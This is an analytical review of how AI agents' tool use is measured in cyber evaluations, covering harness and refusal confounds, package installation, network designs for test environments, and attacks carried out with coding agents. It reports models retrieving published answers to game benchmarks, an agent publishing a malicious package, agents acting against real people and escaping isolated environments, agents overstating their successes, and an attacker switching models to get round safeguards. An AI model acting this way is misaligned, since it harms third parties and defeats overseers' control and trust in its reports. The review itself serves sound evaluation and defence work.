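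*Known By Their Actions* (2026) measured how accurately web-browsing agents could be identified from a record of their actions, either as one of 14 models or as one of ten model families. In four settings, accuracy was 73% to 79% for individual models and 75% to 81% for families. The small gap suggests that models in the same family behave differently. If they behaved almost identically, the method would often confuse them, and accuracy would be much higher for families than for individual models. But most of the ten families must have had only one or two models, which would keep the gap small anyway.

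### Other explanations for a family difference

Training could give a model family lasting habits, for example if a developer trains successive models on similar data and the same harness functions. Outside researchers can rarely test this directly because developers keep their training data secret. They can check whether a habit persists across generations, and the evidence so far is mixed at best. The preference for `dirb` appeared in all four Claude models that Ren and colleagues tested, but their use of security tools fell sharply from one generation to the next. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, the preference for Python appeared in only one of developer A's four models.

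These two studies are too old to establish how much current Claude, GPT, Gemini or Chinese open-weight models differ. They show that one model can be a poor guide to its successors. In HackWorld, the Claude family would have seemed to depend on security tools if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been the only Claude model tested, and to avoid them if only Opus 4 had been.

Refusals can distort comparisons between models because researchers often choose models that refuse less. Lu and Chen chose GPT-5.5 for Codex because, in their experience, it refused security tasks less often. Pasquini and colleagues left out most of the strongest proprietary models because of their restrictions, and used Claude Opus 5 through a special access programme. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 could not reliably complete the attack workflow because it refused or stopped partway through.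 That paper argues for specialised security models and tests one that its own authors built.

Refusals can also change the tool counts of models that remain in a study. If a model reads files but refuses to run attack programs, its log will be full of file-reading commands, which could look like a preference for simple tools. Claude Opus 5's many unanswered requests in KaliBench suggest that the problem also affects recent models.

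Some models also work better in a particular harness. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well coding agents fix bugs in real software. In a harness from the company EPAM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, while GPT-4o got one of its worst, 26%. GPT-4o scored 38% to 39% in two other harnesses, so comparing the two models only in EPAM's harness would overstate the gap between them.

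*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that on a different test, with 15 tasks and four harnesses, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 53% and 73% depending on the harness, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 between 47% and 67%. These ranges overlap, so either model could have come out ahead if the two had run in different harnesses. Some of this variation is chance, because there was only one attempt per task.

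Tool use also depends on the harness. In Peng and colleagues' logs, GPT-5.2's use of Python varied with the harness. The two versions of PentestGPT that Lovelace and colleagues compared also differed in how much a person helped. In the older version, which used Kimi K2.5, a human operator described the screen to the model when a step needed a graphical program.

Context length and budget can also make models look more different than they are. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, B1 had a shorter context window than the other models, and an attempt ended when the window was full. Most models typically wrote 100 or fewer characters of commentary per message, but A1, B2 and B3 wrote about 1,000, so they had less of their budget left for running tools.

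Giving every model the same number of steps is fair in one sense, but it favours models that need fewer steps and can understate what slower ones could do with more. GPT-4o-mini reached Erdem's limit in 72 of 100 runs, including 49 in which it had already broken into all three services. In HackWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 11% of tasks with either 15 or 50 steps and 17% with 100.

### Separating the explanations

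To separate a family's habits from those of individual models, researchers need several models per family. Running a single model more often doesn't solve the problem. Suppose they want to estimate the share of runs in which a family uses a security tool. If they test m models and n runs in total, with the runs split evenly between models, the standard error of the family's average is approximately:

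> standard error = √(M² / m + R² / n)

In HackWorld, the standard deviation between the four Claude models was about 28 percentage points. The standard deviation between single runs is 50 points for a yes-or-no outcome that occurs half the time.

With 100 runs of one model, the standard error is √(28² + 50² / 100), or about 28 points. Splitting the same 100 runs evenly across four models reduces it to √(28² / 4 + 50² / 100), or about 15 points. Even 10,000 runs of one model would leave the error at about 28 points, because almost all of it comes from the choice of model.

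The models also need to run in several harnesses. *Model or Scaffold?* shows how such data can be analysed. It divides an agent's ability into three parts:

> ability = effect of the model + effect of the harness + effect of the pairing

Among models run in at least two harnesses, and harnesses used with at least two models, the model accounted for 81% of the variation, the harness for 14% and the pairing of the two for 5%. The pairing term covers cases where a harness suited one model better than another, as EPAM's did.

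These shares concern the ability to fix software, so they may not apply to security tasks or to the choice of tools. They also depend on which agents the data include. In a larger set of runs that each used one known model, the harness accounted for 24% of the variation and the model for 68%. But most models in the full data had run in only one harness, so the two effects were hard to separate. Including a wide range of old and new models should also increase the model's share, so the harness may matter more among models of similar ability.

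A study of security tools could compare four model families, using three models from each with staggered release dates that match across families. Each model would attempt each of 20 tasks five times in each of three harnesses, for a total of 3,600 runs, fewer than the UK AI Security Institute collected. At least one harness should be independent of all four developers, and none should run only its own developer's models. In Pasquini and colleagues' test for identifying harnesses, Claude Opus 5 ran only in Anthropic's Claude Code, so the test could not separate the model's effects from the harness's.

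A fair comparison of model families would need to give every model the same installed programs, prompt and amount of conversation history. Running part of the study with a larger budget would show whether a difference disappears when slower models have more time. Researchers should record refusals, policy blocks and server faults separately, and log every program that starts, including those inside scripts. A difference between families would be convincing if it were larger than the differences within each family and appeared in every harness. If it appeared in only one harness, the fit between the model and that harness would be a likelier explanation.

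## Runs in which agents can install or download tools

An agent with a network connection can download a program that wasn't preinstalled, so its score depends less on which tools the evaluator chose. But finding and installing a program takes time and often goes wrong. The agent can also use the connection to look up the answer or to act on computers outside the test.

### What an agent has to do

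An agent usually discovers that a program or library is missing when it tries to use it and gets an error. If the agent doesn't try the program and instead writes a script or gives up, its log won't show that the program was missing. The error can also be misleading, because the program may be installed in a folder that the shell doesn't search.

Next, the agent needs the name of the right package, which isn't always the name in the error. A script that imports `yaml` needs the PyYAML package, and one that imports `PIL` needs Pillow. Guessing is risky because anyone can publish on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, under a name that nobody else has taken. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package there, believing that the registry was part of a simulation.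 The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An agent that installs a package because its name looks right could also run malicious code. A Linux distribution's own repository is usually safer, because its maintainers decide what goes in, but it has fewer programs and often older versions.

The download may then conflict with software already on the machine. Suppose a new program needs version 2 of a library, while an existing program works only with version 1. Upgrading the library lets the new program run but breaks the existing one. The usual solution is to give the new program a separate environment, which is a folder with its own copies of the libraries. An agent that doesn't think of this may switch back and forth between the two versions and get a new error each time.

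At some point the agent should stop trying and write a substitute. Let q be the chance that an installation works, i the seconds it takes to try, and w the seconds it takes to write a script instead. If the agent tries to install first and writes the script only if that fails, the average time is:

> i + (1 − q) × w

This is less than w, the time for writing the script straight away, when i < q × w. If an attempt takes 60 seconds and a script takes 200, installing first is faster on average as long as it works more than 30% of the time. (The calculation assumes that the script always works and that the installed program does the job at once.)

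Under a time limit, repeated installation attempts can make an agent fail a task that it could have solved without any new tool. With 300 seconds, the agent can still finish the script after one failed installation. After two failures it has 180 seconds left, which is too little to finish.

### Counts of installs and downloads

None of the evaluators and AI companies whose tests appear below reports the number of installs or downloads per run for any model family. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, comes closest. According to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, installing software packages was the most common reason agents used the internet in its evaluations. CAISI doesn't give numbers for this or break it down by model.

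Anyone who published counts of tool installations would have to define them carefully. An agent might run three installation commands, of which two fail and the third installs one program and the 12 libraries it depends on. A researcher could report that as one, three or 13 installs. The count might also include a program that the agent never ran.

### An experiment with 15 cryptography tasks

*Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Iordache, 2026) directly tests what open access adds. It is a small-scale bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, but it reports enough detail for readers to check its conclusions.

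Three models each attempted 15 cryptography tasks three times in each of three configurations, for a total of 405 runs. In the first configuration, the agent could only read the files and reason about them. In the second, it could also run Python with the standard library, the set of functions that comes with the language. In the third, it had internet access and could install any Python package or command-line tool. Each run had a limit of 300 seconds and 25 steps. The table shows the number of successful runs, out of 45 for each model:

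| | Reasoning only | Standard Python | Open access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 3 | 18 | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 2 | 22 | 24 |
| All three models | 7 (5.2%) | 58 (43.0%) | 53 (39.3%) |

Being able to run code made a large difference. Cryptography tasks often require exact arithmetic on very large numbers, which a model can't do reliably by writing out text. Adding open access made no clear difference overall.

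The average combines one large gain with many small losses. On a task that required finding prime numbers, agents with open access installed a library that has a ready-made function for this, and successes rose from one to eight out of nine runs. On the other 14 tasks combined, successes fell from 57 to 45 out of 126, though open access did allow one run to solve a task that no run had solved in the other configurations. On most tasks, the option to install software seems to have been a distraction.

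Iordache concludes that a model needs a certain level of reasoning ability to benefit from open access, and that weaker models do better without it. The evidence is thin, since Haiku had seven fewer successes with open access and Grok 4.1 Reasoning had two more. If the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for Haiku's change goes from a loss of about 35 points to a gain of about 3. The interval for Grok 4.1 Reasoning is about as wide and easily includes zero.

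The explanation for the losses is also uncertain. Iordache blames failed installations, conflicts between packages and badly written install commands. On the nine tasks that agents solved in both configurations, successful runs took 83 seconds with open access and 69 without it, which fits that explanation. But the number of runs that hit the time limit fell from 75 to 68 with open access. Haiku had two crashes with open access, and another 12 runs that failed without crashing or running out of time. It had no such failures with standard Python. Those 12 runs may have reached the step limit or ended in a wrong answer, but the thesis doesn't break them down.

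A fourth configuration, with the useful libraries already installed and no network, would have separated the benefit of the libraries from the drawbacks of obtaining them. Iordache recommends a preconfigured environment when a task can't be done without specialised tools, but didn't test one. The 300-second limit also puts installation at a disadvantage, because a one-minute download uses a fifth of the run but would hardly matter in an evaluation that lasts for hours. The models are about a year old or more, and newer ones may well handle packages better.

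### Fetching the answer instead of a tool

The prompt in the Delft experiment banned searching for solutions, and the logs of the 135 open-access runs contained no requests to sites with published solutions. Other evaluators have found cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI used language models to search its old test logs for cheating, which they define as solving a task in a way that makes the measurement invalid.

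CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified, the test of bug fixing in real software, with internet access so that agents could install the libraries they needed. Developers had long since fixed the bugs, so newer versions of the software contained the fixes. In two runs, OpenAI's o3 obtained a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair and used it to produce its answer. Its methods included downloading code from GitHub and installing the latest version with the package manager. A rule that allows package installation doesn't prevent the second method, because the agent gets the answer with the same kind of command it would use to get a tool.

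The cyber cases came from Cybench. Many of its tasks have solutions online because competitors wrote them up after the original contests. GPT-5 used published solutions or flags to solve tasks in three runs, and o3 did so in one. CAISI found no such successes by the other models, which included several from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

These cases were rare. They made up at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs, and the retrieved fixes made up at least 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified logs. Hamin and Edelman call these figures lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases. The comparison between models is weak because CAISI collected the logs for other purposes, with different numbers of attempts per model.

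Retrieval has since become much more common, at least in coding tests. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain), a study by the coding-tool company Cursor, examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, another test based on real bugs. In 63% of its successful runs, the model retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor removed the software's change history from the machine and limited network access to a list of package registries, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

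Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points, or 63%, but the score fell by only 14 points under the restrictions. If the restrictions affected no other tasks, the model could solve about three quarters of the tasks for which it had retrieved a fix without the published fix.

The size of the drop also varied between models, so open access can change their ranking. Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points on the same test, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one. Cursor prefers its own private benchmark, so it has some interest in showing that public ones are unreliable, but the result is more credible because the largest drop it reported was for its own model.

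CAISI responded by running its coding evaluations fully offline, but it still lets agents in its cyber evaluations install packages and use certain approved sites. The difference makes sense because the latest version of a library often contains the fix for an old bug, while a general security tool rarely contains the answer to a CTF. CAISI also considers some other internet use legitimate in cyber tasks, such as reading documentation or looking up the factors of a large number in a public database.

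CAISI also rewrote its prompts. The old Cybench prompt did not tell models that looking up solutions was forbidden, so the agents that did this broke no stated rule. The prompt for another test, in which agents attack software with a known flaw, banned looking up any additional information about the flaw. CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download and study the software's source code, as a human researcher would, so the new prompt allows that but bans published analyses and attacks. CAISI also recommends checking transcripts for violations, since a model that ignores the rules could otherwise score higher than one that follows them.

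Agents can still take shortcuts when the network is closed. On the same test of known flaws, agents got credit in 4.8% of logs by crashing the target with a generic attack instead of using the flaw they were given. CAISI also found that some agents had read a Cybench flag in a configuration file left within their reach.

### The July 2026 incident

An agent with open internet access can also affect people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which seven models made 122 runs on two cyber ranges. AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no evidence of harm, but says that several attempts came close to succeeding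 and that human vigilance stopped them.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are not reliable rates for either model, because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity. Some agents also found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. Open access therefore also undermined the statistics, which assume that repeated runs are independent.

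AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look impossible within the intended limits. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where the prompt was correct. The instructions did not require them to keep to the test network or to leave real people alone. Monitoring was also too slow. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and AISI learned of them only when its general security system detected unusual traffic. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not reconsidered soon enough.

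AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed how it designs evaluations. It was then able to resume most of its testing. Under the policy in the incident report, staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default.

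### Limits at Anthropic and OpenAI

The agents in the AISI evaluation had permission to use the internet, but Claude has also reached real organisations' systems from tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic found three such incidents, involving six runs, in a review of 141,006 runs. According to the prompt, the machines had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with an outside company that ran the test environments had left them connected. The models at first mistook the real systems for part of the exercise.

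Earlier in July, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw. They compromised four services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Security experts interviewed for *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) thought ordinary network restrictions might no longer be enough for the most capable models.

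Both companies have since restricted access. Under Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), cyber evaluations by default have no outside connection except to the model, and testers must verify this before each evaluation. Outside testers who need internet access for a pre-release model must determine with Anthropic whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its permitted scope. They must also confirm that each task is solvable, and phrase network limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims that may be false.

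In October, Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic had cut off all live web access for its internal evaluations. The company had found cases in which Claude submitted real web forms or worked around restrictions on websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes these cases as much less severe than the earlier incidents and their effects as minimal.

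OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from the same month, announced offline environments for training and evaluating its most advanced models. In *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, Campbell (2026) links the change to the series of incidents. These limits apply to the companies' own research and testing, not to attackers who run a model on their own machines.

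### Four network designs

An evaluator who wants to study tool acquisition safely has several options between a sealed machine and the open internet:

| | What it measures | What it hides | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network, tools preinstalled | Use of tools that the evaluator chose | Whether the agent could find and install others | An unnoticed connection, or answers left on the machine |
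| Local copy of package repositories | Finding and installing packaged tools, and fixing version problems | Use of newer or unpackaged code from public sites | The copy may include a published fix |
| Approved list of sites | Installing tools and using selected references | The value of sites that aren't on the list | Agents may be able to publish on an approved site |
| Open internet | Roughly what an attacker with the same model could do | Whether the agent solved the task or found the answer | Harm to real people and systems |

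A sealed machine gives the most repeatable results, but the score then depends on which programs the evaluator installed. The gain that Merves and colleagues measured on their Kali system suggests that this choice can matter as much as the choice of model. If agents try and fail to install the same program in many runs, the evaluator probably should have included it.

With a local copy, the evaluator stores package repositories on a server inside the test network. The agent can search for packages, install them and run into realistic version conflicts, but it can't contact anyone outside. The evaluator can also freeze the copy at a particular date. If a test concerns a bug that developers fixed in March, a copy from February lets agents install the affected library without giving them the fix. Freezing the copy also gives every model the same packages, even if the tests are months apart.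 The main practical drawback is the work of building and storing the copy. The server must also have no internet connection, or an agent that broke into it could use it to reach the internet.

A list of approved sites takes less work and can include documentation and online databases, but it controls only where an agent connects, not what it does there. GitHub hosts security tools, published solutions and discussions between real people under the same address. PyPI allows uploads as well as downloads, as the Mythos 5 incident showed. A safer version would let agents download from approved sites but block uploads, messages and new accounts. The evaluator should also enforce the list on the network itself. Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes got around limits built into its web-fetching function. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, also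 advises against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

Open internet access is the most realistic of the four designs, and the only one that shows whether an agent can find an obscure tool on a site the evaluator never thought of. But it makes scores harder to compare over time, since new tools and published solutions keep appearing. A model tested in December may do better than one tested in June only because someone posted a solution in between. After the July incident, few evaluators are likely to accept this design for their most capable models without live monitoring.

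For most questions about tool acquisition, a local copy seems the best choice. An evaluator could run the same tasks on three sealed networks, with only basic programs, with basic programs and a local copy, and with a full set of tools preinstalled. The results would show how much of the benefit of good tools an agent can obtain for itself:

> share recovered = (score with local copy − score with basic programs) / (score with full tools − score with basic programs)

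If the agent scored 30% with basic programs, 36% with the local copy and 40% with the full tools, it would have recovered 60% of the benefit. This share could exceed 100% if the agent found useful tools that the evaluator had left out, or be negative if installing software wasted more time than it saved, as may have happened to Haiku in the Delft experiment. When the full tools add only about ten points, small random changes in any of the three scores can change the share a lot, so the evaluator would need several runs per task.

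## Tool use in real attacks and by ordinary coding agents

Attackers can install any program they like, so real attacks show which tools they use when no evaluator restricts the options. The attacker, the model, or whoever built the platform that connects them may choose the tools.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms "a handful of successful intrusions". The attackers relied mainly on open-source security-testing programs, such as network scanners and password crackers, and developed little malware.

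The attackers put most of their own work into connecting these programs to Claude. They built servers using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software, which let Claude run commands on dedicated testing machines, control a browser and check whether an attack had worked. People therefore decided which kinds of tools to offer. Anthropic gives no counts of commands or programs, so it is unclear how much choice this left Claude. Claude also wrote some attack code tailored to flaws it had found.

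Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning to attacking. The split depends on the measure. In the report's two worked examples, a person spent 2 to 20 minutes on a sequence that took Claude one to six hours, so the human share of the total time was about 1% to 14%. The human share of requests would be smaller, because Claude performed several operations per second at its peak. The estimate also doesn't seem to include building the servers, which is when people made their main decisions about tools.

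Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as server addresses that others can search for. Independent researchers disputed the account because this left them little to check.

There is better evidence from a later attack because investigators recovered a forensic record. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person used a similar set-up to break into nine Mexican government agencies. According to the IT news site ITbranschen, the attacker's two commercial AI tools generated over 5,300 commands in 34 sessions. That average of about 156 commands per session shows that agents do extensive command-line work in real intrusions, but we can't tell from the total which programs they ran.

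### Software that agents wrote for attackers

In several 2026 cases, attackers had coding agents write their software. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes three investigations by Gambit Security. In one, the operator of a scheme called Zerofot used Codex and Claude Code to build a scanner that searched exposed files for login details. Zerofot collected 2,975 working keys and logins from 1,742 computers in seven weeks. Another investigation covered RAGE, a Python program that breaks into servers and installs cryptocurrency miners. An AI appears to have written much of RAGE, and the operator gets advice from a DeepSeek model while the program runs.

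Some new attack software relied on known methods. *Keep going bro you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis by Cisco's threat research group, Talos, draws on prompt logs and files that attackers left behind. One operator had an AI collect public research on a known web flaw and extend publicly available attack code. This produced a fast scanner that picked out likely targets and a slower program that broke in and collected passwords and keys.

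The new parts mainly let the operator repeat a known attack across a list of 9,180 computers and organise the results. The code had mislabelled flaws, duplicated sections and features that didn't work. The files it collected came from 54 targets. Like the espionage group, this operator mostly built software to run existing attack tools at scale.

Some attackers have used AI for more original work. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, an advanced Linux malware framework that a skilled developer built with AI from detailed specifications. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence team found criminals using an attack on a previously unknown flaw. The team believes AI helped develop the attack.

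Attackers differed greatly in how much they left to the model. The operator with 9,180 targets wrote standing instructions that told the agent to research each online service before writing code for it. A settings file listed 121 command patterns that the agent could run without asking. By contrast, Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a man who gave instructions as vague as "recon this". Researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 of his sessions. In many cases, Claude investigated the exposed services, looked for flaws and wrote the attack code with little further direction.

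The clearest example of a model choosing existing programs is a set of 64 sessions that Cisco Talos recovered from a Portuguese-speaking operator, who may have been a legitimate security tester. The operator often asked only for an outcome. The model issued more than 500 shell actions, and chose and ran the programs that gathered information about the targets. It also wrote a password guesser for one type of login system, and the guesser tried about 1.9 million passwords without success. Some agents in CTF logs also used existing programs for routine surveying and wrote their own code for more specific jobs.

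Agents can also use software that is already on the victim's computers. In Gambit's remaining case, a suspected ransomware operator had Claude Code copy data with the database server's own backup commands. At an Australian energy company, Claude tried to change a firewall's settings, and when that failed, it edited the whole configuration and uploaded it. The firewall then became unreachable. Unlike a failed workaround in a test, this could alert a real victim.

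It can be hard to tell whether an AI wrote a program. Cisco Talos found an AI assistant on servers belonging to the operator of a cryptocurrency-mining scheme, but none of the recovered conversations linked the assistant to the mining software.

### Artex

Check Point's November 2026 analysis covers Artex, an AI platform for penetration testing. Criminals run many copies of it but didn't create it. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) reports that a pseudonymous developer published it in July 2026 for authorised testing, and that attackers adopted it within weeks. Gibson's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that the developer withdrew the source code after attacks on South Korean banks, but that it remains available through other people's copies.

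The operator gives Artex a target and an objective. A planner agent divides the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with security tools. The platform provides a way to run these tools, the operator can connect more, and the agents choose which to use for each task.

Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted Artex, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible. Ten had exposed their databases by mistake, so Check Point could read the operators' instructions and the agents' messages. In one cryptocurrency campaign, the operators set 292 objectives and gave no further instructions. The agents produced 400,791 messages, or about 1,370 per objective, and reported 230 findings.

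The campaign earned nothing. Agents sometimes took a successful response from a server as proof that they had stolen cryptocurrency. In the espionage campaign, Claude similarly claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work.

Most of the ten installations used Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's Flash family, while three had American models configured. One operator switched to Chinese models after Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards intervened. Operators can change the model without changing the platform, so one campaign's log can mix the choices of several models. A count of the programs in such a log would be weak evidence of which programs any one model tends to choose.

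Attackers had adopted similar platforms before Artex. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* describes Hexstrike-AI, a platform from 2025 whose agents run over 150 security tools. It turns a vague instruction into a sequence of precise steps, much as the research toolkit Incalmo does. Another such platform, Hephaestus, combines free scanners with online services that search leaked passwords or map devices on the internet. An agent in a sealed test environment can't use these online services, so even with a full Kali installation it lacks some of the resources a real attacker has.

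### Claude Code on RAND's challenges

The research organisation RAND has tested whether people without hacking skills can get similar results from an ordinary coding agent. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes its first test, a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute. The 157 participants, half of whom had access to AI models, attempted three multi-step attacks. On the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant.

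RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, as Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*:

| | Trial with people | Test of Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 to January 2026 | Models available in April 2026 |
| AI | 2025 models used as chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
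| Who carried out the attack | The participant | The agent |
| Time per challenge | Up to eight hours | Under an hour |
| Harder challenges | Nearly all participants failed | The agent solved all of them |

The model costs for all the challenges came to less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only to deal with hung processes.

A participant with a chatbot still had to turn its advice into working commands, while Claude Code could run a command, read the error and try again. That probably explains part of the improvement, but Claude Code also used newer models. RAND could separate the two effects by running the 2025 models in Claude Code. Refusals may also have held participants back. Half of those with AI access had a request refused, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups.

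The help with hung processes was minor but could still matter, because a researcher may recognise the problem faster than a novice. RAND didn't test novices using Claude Code, so its claim that users without expertise can now solve these challenges is an inference from the simple prompts. The OALABS case supports that claim, since a low-skilled attacker used Claude Code to break into real companies.

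According to RAND's summary, Claude Code can write and run attack scripts on demand, whereas unskilled attackers used to depend on code from better programmers. The summary does not name individual programs or show how often the agent wrote its own tools when an existing program would have worked.

In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. Unless RAND reset the target and repeated the run, that model's time and cost underestimate what an attack from scratch would take. The challenges also had no defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding them to future tests.

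### Which attacks come to light

Many of these cases became public because an attacker was careless. The man in the OALABS case ran his agents on someone else's server, and the owner downloaded his files. The ten exposed Artex databases came from fewer than 1% of the live installations that Check Point found, and their operators may have been less competent than most. Check Point Research says more capable attackers leave far fewer traces in online forums. If these attackers also build more of their own software, as VoidLink's developer did, the public cases make attackers seem more reliant on existing tools than they are.

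AI companies' evidence is limited in a different way, because each company sees only how its own models are used. Anthropic thinks the espionage campaign probably reflects how attackers use other leading models too, but it had no data on them. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware leaves no record with any provider.

Installation counts are also a poor guide to the number of attacks. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports over 1,400 exposed copies of Artex in early November. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 8,427 in December, counted by IP address. Some of the difference may be real growth, but one installation can appear at several addresses over time. Legitimate testers also use Artex, so an installation isn't necessarily an attack.

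Check Point, Cisco and Gambit sell security products or services, and Anthropic uses its report to encourage defenders to adopt AI, so all four have reasons to make the threat look serious. Their less alarming findings, such as the campaign that earned nothing and the attack code that didn't work properly, are therefore easier to trust than broad claims about a new era of attacks.

### Recognising and attributing an attack

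Investigators learn less about who is responsible for an attack when the tools are common. Many legitimate testers run the same scanners, and Cisco Talos found that both ordinary criminals and groups linked to China use Artex, so traces of it do little to narrow down the suspects. RAND warns that agents could complicate attribution further by building on earlier break-ins, since one victim's systems might then contain traces of two unrelated attackers.

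The range of an attacker's techniques has also become less informative. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the least skilled attackers in its data used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Attackers' level of risk also didn't correlate with whether they used Claude Code, a chat window or a direct connection to the model. The stage of the attack at which they used AI was often more informative. Anthropic's *Attack navigator* explains that the risk score combines an attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so these results depend partly on Anthropic's judgements.

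Agents also create evidence that a human attacker might not. Gambit found descriptions and labels in victims' systems that could reveal an attack. The man in the OALABS case asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name, and later confirmed his home IP address to Claude. Investigators can find Artex installations by searching the internet for its control panel, although this doesn't identify the operator.

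Most of this evidence comes from agents' logs and attackers' mistakes rather than from the choice of tools, and a careful attacker could avoid leaving much of it. Custom software may be easier to trace, because two attacks that use the same unusual program probably have a common source. But an attacker can now easily have an agent rewrite that program, which would weaken the link between the attacks. Even if investigators could recognise the model from its commands, they would still have to find out who was using it.

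## What a cyber score measures when the tool supply changes

The solve rate on a fixed set of tasks depends on the model m, the harness h and the environment e, so it can be written as S(m, h, e). Evaluators usually publish it as if it depended only on the model. The environment consists of the programs the agent can run or obtain and the rules for its network access. The harness includes limits on time and tokens, which also affect the solve rate. On AISI's two earlier ranges, each doubling of the computing budget improved performance by about the same amount.

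The tool dependence of a model in a given harness is the difference between two such rates:

> D(m, h) = S(m, h, full tool supply) − S(m, h, bare shell)

Here, a bare shell means an environment with the operating system's standard programs, an interpreter such as Python, and no network connection except to the target. A full tool supply adds a large set of security programs and a way to obtain more. Evaluators could reasonably define these terms differently, so they need to describe both environments when they report a result.

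Only the environment changes in this definition. The gain that Merves and colleagues measured on Kali is close to a tool dependence. However, their Kali system also had extra agents, which belong to the harness, and their Ubuntu system was probably far from bare. Booz Allen's result for a Sonnet model came from an attack harness that also connected the model to tools, so it reflects changes to both the harness and the environment.

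### An invented example

Suppose a government requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of a set of network attack tasks. Two models attempt the tasks in the same harness, with 100 attempts in each environment. All the numbers are invented:

| | Bare shell | Full tool supply | Tool dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Model B | 25% | 60% | 35 points |

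Model A scores higher with a bare shell, where neither model crosses the threshold, but Model B scores higher with full tools and is the only one to cross it. Each ranking is correct for its environment, but an evaluator who ran only the bare-shell test would consider Model A more dangerous and require safeguards for neither model.

This could happen if Model A writes good scripts and so gains little from ready-made programs, while Model B plans attacks well but can't write a working substitute for a complicated program.

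Measuring tool dependence takes more attempts than measuring a single score, because the errors of both scores add up. Comparing the tool dependence of two models involves four scores. If all the attempts are independent, the standard error of the 30-point difference between B and A is:

> √((0.25 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 100) ≈ 0.096

The 95% interval runs from 11 to 49 points. With 20 attempts per score instead of 100, it would run from −12 to 72, and the evaluator couldn't tell which model depended more on its tools.

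### Strong tools or a fixed minimum

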